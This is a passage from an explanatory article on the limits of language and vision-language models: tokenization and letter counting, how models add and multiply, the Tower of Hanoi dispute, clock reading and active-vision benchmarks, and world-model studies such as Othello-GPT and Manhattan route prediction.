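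The original question no longer works as a test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now answer it correctly, and presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained the models on it. In November 2025, slightly changed versions still caused errors. Gemini miscounted when the question added an extra "r" to "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on similar questions. These hand-picked examples show that the weakness still existed, but not how common it was, and they predate the models of late 2026.

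The weakness affects practical tasks as well as word games. Hou, Hu and Zhang point out in *SubTokenTest* that reading a map drawn in text characters, or a table laid out with spaces, also depends on the characters inside the tokens. A model that can run code can easily avoid the problem for simple counting, because one line of code can count the r's in any word.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Numbers pass through the same tokenizer. In many models, any number up to three digits is a single token, so the model receives "36" as one unit, not as a 3 and a 6. It can't line up the digits in columns as a schoolchild would, but it usually gets short sums right without writing any steps.

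Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One uses features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other tracks only the last digits, and includes a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, which favours answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the answer is 95. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 in either direction without changing the result.

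The last-digit feature is also active in places that don't look like addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to compute the last digit, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

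When asked how it got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The last-digit pathway resembles the first step of that method, but the researchers found that the model uses the estimate instead of a carry. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, and separately learned to add by being trained to predict correct answers. If so, a model's description of its own method is weak evidence about that method. However, the tracing technique captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

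### Circles, rules or both

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the same skill in terms of geometry. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100, of which the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Each model represents a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

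This representation is called a generalised helix because a point that moves round a circle as it climbs traces a helix. The circle with T = 10 completes a turn every ten numbers, so a number's position on it gives its last digit. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, add their angles, 216 and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Nanda and colleagues found the same method in the 113-hour clock network, but the periods here suit decimal numbers.

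To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal activity for that number with the helix version of the original number. At the layer where this had the most effect, it raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average. Copying the exact original activity raised it by 8.34, and a polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix fitted less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers. The researchers couldn't find the step that combines the two helices into a third, though they suspect that it uses trigonometric identities.

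*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines individual units in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and describes a "bag of heuristics" in which each important unit follows a narrow rule. For 226 − 68, one unit in Llama 3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Suppose another unit favours answers that end in 8. Together, the two units favour 158, 168 and 178, and further rules have to separate those. No single unit determines the answer, but their combined effects give the correct number the highest score.

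About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the models' arithmetic, and 91% of these units in Llama 3-8B matched a recognisable rule. Disabling all the units behind one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums that rule applied to. Sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules than sums it got right, but those rules contributed less to the correct answer.

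The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A unit that uses the circle with T = 10 will respond to every tenth number, so a plot of its responses will show a rule such as "ends in 8". When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important units with combinations of waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The helix may therefore describe how the model encodes numbers, while the rules describe how individual units use that encoding. Claude's two pathways are consistent with either description.

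Researchers still disagree about whether these mechanisms together count as an algorithm. They handle numbers that fit into one token, whereas the method children learn at school works for numbers of any length. They also develop differently from the clock network's method, which replaced a table of memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B through most of its training and saw the rules accumulate gradually, with no sign that a better method was replacing them. But they acknowledge that a model that receives each digit as a separate token might work differently.

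When numbers are split into separate digits, carrying becomes the hard part. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a one-layer transformer that Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez had trained to add five-digit numbers. It failed on sums like 77778 + 22222 = 100000, in which one carry runs through all the remaining columns. Changing 22222 to 22221 would make the answer 99999, so a network that writes from left to right must work out the last column before it can write the first digit. The network also gets little practice with such sums in training, because with random digits a carry runs through four columns in this way only about once in 22,000 sums.

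### What one digit of a product needs

Multiplication makes nearly every digit of the answer depend on many digits of the input. Write the first number's digits as a₃a₂a₁a₀ and the second's as b₃b₂b₁b₀, so that a₀ and b₀ are the ones. In long multiplication, the digit in position k of the answer comes from adding all the products aᵢbⱼ whose positions add up to k, plus whatever carried over from the position before:

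ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

The answer's digit is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the rest is the next carry.

In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the thousands digit (k = 3) depends on ten of the 16 digit products. Four belong to that position: a₃b₀ = 8 × 5 = 40, a₂b₁ = 3 × 1 = 3, a₁b₂ = 3 × 0 = 0 and a₀b₃ = 1 × 5 = 5, for a total of 48. The other six come from the three lower positions, which have three, two and one products, and they produce a carry of 1. Adding this carry gives ĉ₃ = 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The next digit depends on 13 products.

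In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks of the same design, each with two layers and four attention heads. Both wrote the answer's digits starting from the ones place, which makes carrying easier. The first trained on 80,800 questions with their answers and got less than 1% of new products right. A 12-layer network did no better.

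The second network reached 100%. It trained on the same problems, but at first each example also included the intermediate steps, written out as partial products and their running sum. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted a few more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. Deng and colleagues had developed this procedure, known as implicit chain of thought, a little earlier. It makes the network do internally the steps it previously wrote out.

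To see what the failed network lacked, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. Every output digit in the successful network responded to the inputs it should depend on, but the middle digits in the failed network did not respond to some of theirs. The researchers also tried to estimate ĉₖ from a weighted sum of each network's internal activity, which worked far better for the successful network.

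The successful network uses attention to store and retrieve information about the products of pairs of digits. In the first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer attends to the positions that hold the products needed for that digit. The network encodes digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, much like the language models' helices. Plotted in three dimensions, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it.

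During training, the first network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. The loss on the remaining four digits then stopped falling. Only these four still produced a substantial gradient, but no small change to the weights brought the network closer to storing the products they required.

The researchers' repair was to change the loss. They added a term that penalised the network when a simple readout of its second layer failed to give the correct ĉₖ at each step:

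loss = next-token loss + λ × average of (predicted ĉₖ − true ĉₖ)²

Here λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this hint, the same two-layer design reached 99% without written working at any stage. The failed network was therefore large enough to hold a solution, but gradient descent had not found one. The fix works only for multiplication, though, and requires someone who already knows which intermediate quantity matters. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95%, so one cannot conclude that size never helps.

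*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication involves distant connections only because numbers are written in a line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply by applying the same local step repeatedly. This is a good point about multiplication, but it doesn't solve the transformer's problem, because a language model receives its numbers in a line. The small model's designer also built in two advantages, a layout that suits the task and the ability to repeat a step as often as the task requires.

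### A fixed number of layers

A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce every token, whether the next word is "the" or the result of a long calculation. Within a layer, it processes all positions at the same time, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out, one after another, before producing a token.

Many long calculations need few serial steps. Adding 16 numbers one after another takes 15 steps, but adding them in pairs takes four rounds, from 16 numbers to 8, 4, 2 and 1. Other tasks are harder to shorten. One is tracking a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps two cups at a time. The obvious method takes one step per swap. Combining consecutive swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces 1,000 swaps to ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and nobody knows a practical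 method that avoids this.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Such a circuit consists of simple components that check whether a weighted sum exceeds a limit. The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays the same as inputs get longer, and that the number of digits used for each number inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. To conclude that one pass can't follow the cups through arbitrarily many swaps, we must also assume that fixed-depth circuits of this kind are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. Most specialists believe this, but no one has proved it.

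Multiplication isn't among the problems these theorems exclude, so they don't explain why language models multiply badly, although people sometimes cite them for that. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that fixed-depth threshold circuits can multiply numbers of any length. The theorems also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and don't specify the length at which a particular model will fail. A 100-layer model with suitable weights could handle a great many swaps, but training may not find those weights, as the multiplication networks showed.

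A chain of thought removes the limit, since every written token adds another pass. A model following the cups can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each line requires only a trivial calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a later paper that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the length of the input, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof constructs weights that carry out each step perfectly, but it doesn't show that training will produce them, and a real model makes occasional mistakes.

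### The Illusion of Thinking

Those mistakes accumulate, and they are central to a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave language models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could control. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

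The study compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that long reasoning lets models handle larger puzzles before they fail but doesn't remove the underlying limitation. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

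Accuracy can collapse like this even if the model is equally good at every move. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move ruins the solution. It will solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. However, this calculation doesn't account for the shorter reasoning on harder puzzles.

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the models' failures to the tests. Alex Lawsen, who wrote it with a lot of help from Claude Opus, objected that models have a maximum output length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. He later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained errors, but its main objections still deserve an answer.

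The output limit matters for the largest towers. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could write. A solution for ten disks would take about 10,000, which fits easily, but accuracy had already collapsed by that size. The limit therefore can't explain why accuracy collapsed where it did, although a model might also stop early because it has learned not to produce very long lists.

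The objection about impossible puzzles is correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, so the study marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures. The same model could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves, which supports Lawsen's third point, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

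Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles later in 2025. Reasoning models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles given were solvable, which refutes the most dramatic part of Apple's result. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages, so output limits do not fully explain those failures.

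Lawsen's reply also reported that models could solve the 15-disk tower if they wrote a program that prints the moves. The program needs only a few lines. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. This result shows that the models had access to the method, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the program appears in many textbooks and a model may remember it. Code is the sensible tool for such tasks, as it is for counting letters or multiplying long numbers. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that now multiply correctly may be using tools, so we can no longer tell from a chatbot's right answer what the network itself can do.

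In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error and without having the model write a program. They gave each move to fresh calls of a small language model, which received the current position and a description of the procedure. Several calls voted on every move, and the system discarded answers that looked unreliable. If the mistakes of separate calls are mostly independent, voting makes a wrong move extremely unlikely. The models that failed in Apple's study had to keep track of the puzzle through a long text they had generated, whereas each call here had to get only one move right. People had supplied the procedure and divided up the work in advance. The result therefore shows that a known method can be carried out reliably, but not whether a model could have found the method itself.

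## How models read images

A vision-language model uses a separate network to turn patches of an image into vectors, or lists of numbers, because a text tokenizer cannot process images. Each step can lose details needed to answer a question about the image.

### From pixels to vectors

Many systems shrink large images to save computation. A phone photograph might be 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 pixels high. If a system reduces both sides to a quarter of their length, the image becomes 1,008 by 756 pixels. A two-pixel gap between two lines is then half a pixel wide and shows up as a faint smudge at best.

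The software then cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 14 pixels wide, there are 72 × 54 = 3,888 patches. Each consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The image encoder, usually a transformer, turns each patch into a vector and uses attention to blend in information from other patches. A small network called a connector then converts the vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens. The connector may also merge the vectors of neighbouring patches. Merging them in groups of four would leave 972 vectors for the photograph.

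What the encoder preserves depends on its training. Many encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions and released in 2021. An encoder that can't distinguish a dog from a cat will match captions badly. But captions rarely mention the angle of the dog's tail, so an encoder can reach a low loss without recording it.

Vision networks also organise concepts differently from text networks, which may make the connector's job harder. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested both on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right answer was among the ten closest candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% for every vision model. This is weak evidence about errors in reading images, because some of the analogies rely on relationships that can't be seen,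 such as Paris being the capital of France.

The encoder usually processes an image once, and its output is the same whatever the user asks. This takes little compute and lets developers train the encoder separately. The language model can attend to different image vectors at different steps of a chain of thought, but it can't recover a gap between two lines if none of the vectors encode it.

Human vision depends much more than a model's on looking again. Only a small area at the centre of the gaze is sharp, and the eyes jump to a new spot about three times a second. The psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed in the 1960s that people's eyes took different paths over the same painting depending on what he had asked them about it. Someone who isn't sure whether two lines touch will look straight at the place where they meet.

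Some AI systems can do something similar with tools. Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* distinguishes thinking "about" images from thinking "with" them. When thinking "with" an image, the model crops or enhances part of it and receives the result as new input. Cropping the original phone photograph would restore the two-pixel gap.

### Touching circles and extra legs

*Vision language models are blind* (Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on very simple drawings. The questions included whether two circles overlapped and how many times two lines crossed. The models averaged about 58% correct, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about three quarters right. The title overstates the result, since the models were nearly perfect when the shapes were well apart. They struggled with close or overlapping shapes at several image resolutions, so shrinking the images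 can't be the whole explanation.

An Vo and colleagues tested a different weakness in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models to count the legs or stripes. The models counted almost perfectly in the unaltered pictures but got only about 17% right in the altered ones. Most wrong answers were the usual number. A leg is much larger than a two-pixel gap, so lost detail is an unlikely cause. The models seem to have recognised the animal or logo and answered from memory, as models did with the altered puzzles in an earlier section. Telling them to rely only on the image barely helped.

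Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced several times, so they don't show how current models would do. Researchers have tested clock reading over a longer period.

### Telling the time

To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, work out which is which, measure their angles and convert these into a time. Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a visual reasoning benchmark, in September 2025 with 180 clock faces and four questions about each. The model must first decide whether the clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. In the other questions, it has to add or subtract time, rotate a hand, or convert the time to another time zone.

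The best model at launch read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (the report's summary gives 50.1%). *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol led with 66.7%. Most of the clocks are private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, so memorised answers probably don't explain much of the improvement.

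When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Slightly mismeasuring an angle wouldn't usually cause such large errors, but confusing the hands would. At 4:10, the hour hand points to 125 degrees and the minute hand to 60. A reader who swaps them gets about 2:21, nearly two hours off.

Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* suggests that the problem lies in the training data. Photographs of clocks may be too rare, and most advertisements for watches show 10:10, so a model can learn to associate any watch with that time. Stanford HAI, citing a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, concludes that the difficulty lies more in combining several visual cues than in the data. After the researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, the models improved on familiar styles but not on real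 photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the two hands, it also became worse at judging their direction. This last result supports Stanford HAI's conclusion, but the lack of improvement on unfamiliar clocks would also be expected if the training data were too narrow.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help models read clocks. On an older ClockBench leaderboard, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL 235B scored 39.4% and its reasoning version scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. The versions may differ in other ways, but a long chain of thought is of little use if the model has misread the clock's hands.

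### Seventeen tasks for a moving gaze

*An Exam for Active Observers* presents ActiveVision, a July 2026 test that requires repeated looks at the picture. It has 17 tasks with five items each, grouped into three families. In the scanning tasks, the model must find and count things spread across the image, such as separate regions of grassland in an aerial photograph. In the traversal tasks, it must follow a structure, for example by tracing a rope through its crossings and listing the labelled points along it. In the comparison tasks, it must match shapes or spot differences between distant parts of the image.

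The researchers designed the items so that no short description would contain the answer. A model might summarise an image as "about twenty scattered dots", but twenty dots have 190 distances between them, and any of these could matter. A program drew each item with exact geometry, and an image generator, GPT-image-2, then turned the drawing into a realistic picture with the same layout.

The table shows the number of correct answers without tools, with each model at its highest reasoning effort.

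| | Scanning (25) | Traversal (25) | Comparison (35) | Total (85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 (10.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 (5.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 (4.7%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 (3.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (2.4%) |
| People (average of three) | 23.7 | 25 | 33 | 81.7 (96.1%) |

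GPT-5.5 got two items right with its reasoning switched off, and it also got two right when the researchers withheld the images. Raising its reasoning effort to the maximum increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold and added seven correct answers.

The sample is too small to rank the models. GPT-5.5 got 9 of 85 items right, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%, and Claude Fable 5's could be from 1% to 10%. Scores on single tasks are even less reliable, because a model that solves 45% of such items will still get all five wrong about one time in 20. The gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance, though three participants are too few to show much about how people vary.

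GPT-image-2 could have changed a count or broken a path when it re-rendered the images, but it can't have done so often, because people matched the original answers 96% of the time. The models saw only the realistic versions, so their scores combine the difficulty of the task with that of the textures. In BabyVision, a January 2026 test that uses simple puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 83.3% of the line-tracing items right, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Most of the other models got none of those items right, and Gemini's overall score was only 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults.

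### Undercounting, guessing and "no difference"

ActiveVision identified a typical error in each family of tasks. In scanning tasks, models stopped early, for instance after five or six of ten items, or treated neighbouring items as one. They missed a larger share of the items when there were more to count.

In traversal tasks, models often guessed where a path ended without following it. Three of these tasks require the model to list every point along the path, and no model did so correctly in any of 18 test runs. Most answers went wrong within the first two steps.

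In comparison tasks, models tended to answer from expectation instead of measuring. More reasoning made GPT-5.5 more cautious about reporting differences without making it better at seeing them. Without reasoning, it missed 73% of the real differences and reported a false one in 21% of the identical cases. At medium reasoning effort and above, it answered that there were no differences nearly every time and missed all the real ones.

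The researchers also tested three coding agents, which could write programs to analyse the image and then look at the results. Claude Fable 5 got 50.6% right in this setting, GPT-5.5 got 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 24.7%. The agents did best at comparisons, where a program can cut out a shape and measure it. None of them solved an item that required counting tangled loops. They took 12 to 15 minutes per item, while people took about half a minute.

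One failure shows why code wasn't enough. GPT-5.5 had to count the enclosed regions in a network of strands and beads. A formula from Euler gives the answer for a connected network:

regions = strands − beads + 1

The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, which makes 10 regions. The program confused some of the strands and beads with cracks in the cobblestones behind them. It found only 67 strands and 56 beads, and calculated 12 regions. The agent had drawn the detections over the picture but didn't notice that many strands and beads were unmarked. In a maze, Claude's program mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor, and Claude accepted the path that ran through it.

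No ActiveVision scores for later models appear to be public. On related tests, models have improved but can still score far below people. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked models to find mistakes in 60 photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, giving them the instructions, a zoom tool and Python. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* reports that GPT-6 Astra got 80% right, whereas the leading model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, got 28%. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test with questions such as whether a car will fit through a gap, Astra led 25 models with 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026).

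### Lost, unused or never looked for

*An Exam for Active Observers* concludes that current models lack robust active observation. The failures on long paths are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the models usually failed by the second point along the rope, and finding the first takes little more than one careful look. The models may not have tried to trace the rope at all, or the vectors may have been too vague for them to trace it, no matter how often they returned to those vectors.

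There is direct evidence that encoders lose detail. In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues searched for pairs of photographs that CLIP encoded almost identically despite visible differences, such as the direction an animal was facing. Vision-language models built on such encoders did badly when asked about the differences, though models now score close to the maximum on that test. In 2025, Jiarui Zhang and colleagues found that models often attended to the right part of an image even when they answered questions about small objects incorrectly. Cropping that part and feeding it back in improved the answers without further training, because the models had been receiving too little detail.

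Other experiments show that the vectors can contain information the model doesn't use. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained a simple readout on the output of image encoders and found that it could answer their questions about circles and lines. In 2025, Stephanie Fu, Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer to the camera. The encoders' output was enough to answer well, but complete vision-language models using the same encoders performed near chance. Both studies needed open models because commercial developers don't usually let outsiders read their encoders' output, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

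*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) compared images with text on a search game. A model opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes it has already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.631 with images alone and 0.989 when text accompanied them, although the text added no information about the game. GPT-5 could therefore apply the rules, but not reliably from a picture alone. The format made no significant difference for the 11 human participants. The paper classifies reopening an empty box as a failure to keep track of the game, but a model that misread the picture would make the same mistake.

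Humanity's Sixth Sense attributes 94% of more than 8,500 wrong answers to perception and 5% to logic, but its "perception" label also doesn't distinguish an encoder that loses a detail from a language model that ignores it. Some questions, such as who in a room has unspoken authority, require social judgement too, which is hard to separate from seeing.

The remaining explanation is that training has seldom rewarded models for looking at an image again. A model trained mostly on questions it can answer at one glance has little to gain from a second. The closest test of this idea measures whether models ask for a better view. The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes ProactiveBench, a benchmark in which a model may need to ask the user to move an obstruction. In one part of the benchmark, accuracy was 98.3% when objects were visible and 8.2%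 when blocks hid them, because models guessed or gave up instead of asking.

The researchers then trained two small models with reinforcement learning. They gave a higher reward for a correct answer than for a request, so that a model benefited from asking only when it was stuck. The models' scores rose to 37.4% and 38.6%, above the 34.0% scored by the best of the 22 models in the original comparison. Reward can evidently teach a model to seek a better view, but the scores remained low, and asking a person to move a block is easier than deciding which part of a tangled rope to inspect.

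Additional looks at an image also have to give the model information it can use. Cropping barely improved results on Humanity's Sixth Sense. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a November test with scientific images and inspection tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher, 60% to 59%.

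## Whether the underlying rule has been learned

A puzzle written out in symbols needs no image encoder, and the input contains every fact about the position, so lost visual detail can't explain a model's failure. Puzzles and games are therefore useful for finding out whether a system has learned the rule behind its data or many local tricks that each work in common situations. Ordinary test scores can't be used to tell the two apart, for the same reason that testing on held-out photographs couldn't show that the network relied on rulers beside moles.

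### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest board

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four tray with 15 numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, the science writer Aatish Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch to solve the puzzle. He wrote each solved puzzle as a sentence, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for the tile that moves at each step, and a full stop at the end. A conventional program, which he calls the teacher, solved a million randomly scrambled boards, and the network was trained only on these solutions, learning to predict the next token.

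Bhatia then tested the network on 3,000 new boards. It solved 2,998 of them, and in 2,996 it played exactly the moves the teacher would have. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has 16!/2 (about 10.5 trillion) solvable arrangements and the training data covered about 0.00001% of them.

When he gave the network a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where the right output was a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

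Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are very rarely close to solved. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards probably included none.

The failure is more surprising than this suggests, because every training solution passes through a board that is one move from done. The network had been trained on that last move a million times, but always at the end of a long list of moves. A solver that tracked the tiles and chose its moves from their positions should treat the same board the same way whether it came first or last. Perhaps the network learned how the teacher's solutions usually open, and used such an opening where none was needed.

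The network did learn something general. On one new board it played 88 legal moves in a row and reached the solution, which no table of memorised boards could do. Its method seems to work across the range of scrambled boards and fail outside it. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure, but developers can fill only the gaps that somebody has noticed.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

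A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of a situation. The best-known evidence that next-token training can produce one comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps against another of the player's discs, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. Working out the legal moves therefore requires knowing the colour of every disc, which can change many times during a game.

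In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, now called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. The lists gave only the squares played, with nothing about colours, flips or the shape of the board. After the network had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was illegal about 0.01% of the time. The researchers also chose one of Othello's four possible opening moves and trained a network on data without any games that began with it. That network still almost always made legal moves in games that began with that move.

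To test whether Othello-GPT's internal activity represents the board, researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that takes in that activity and predicts the contents of each square. The probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the activity came from an untrained network.

A probe can show that information is present, but the network may not be using it. Li's group therefore altered the activity partway through the network until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The predicted moves then closely matched the legal moves on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 without the alteration. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been looking up familiar positions.

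This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to choose its moves. Researchers who examined its units in 2024 described the way it computes the board as a "bag of heuristics", similar to the narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models. A network can apparently build a usable world model out of such local rules.

### Two routes to the same corner

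*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking for legal moves is too easy a test. In its example game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

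Their own tests come from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems that move between a finite number of states. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, some continuation, possibly a long one, must be possible after only one of them. Suppose a driver can go north or east from either of two street corners, but can go north twice only from the first, because the road north from the second ends at a river after one block. A test has to look at least two moves ahead to tell these corners apart.

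Vafa and colleagues applied this to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

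The same-state test compares two routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. It counts a turn as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%. The different-states test looks at continuations that are valid from one state but not from another, and measures the fraction the model gets right. A perfect score on either test is 1.

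| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable by probe | Same-state test | Different-states test | Valid trips with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | at least 99% |

On ordinary trips, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of the origin and destination pairs that were not in its training data. To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. Replacing 1% of turns lowered this model's share of valid trips from 99% to 69%. Its training data included no trips that left the shortest route, just as the training data for Bhatia's network included no easy starting boards.

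The researchers also tried to draw the map that a model's directions implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added false streets only when no real ones fit the directions. The resulting map of Manhattan had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into perfect directions at the model's error rate. The map from those directions looked much more like the real one, so occasional mistakes alone don't explain the model's map.

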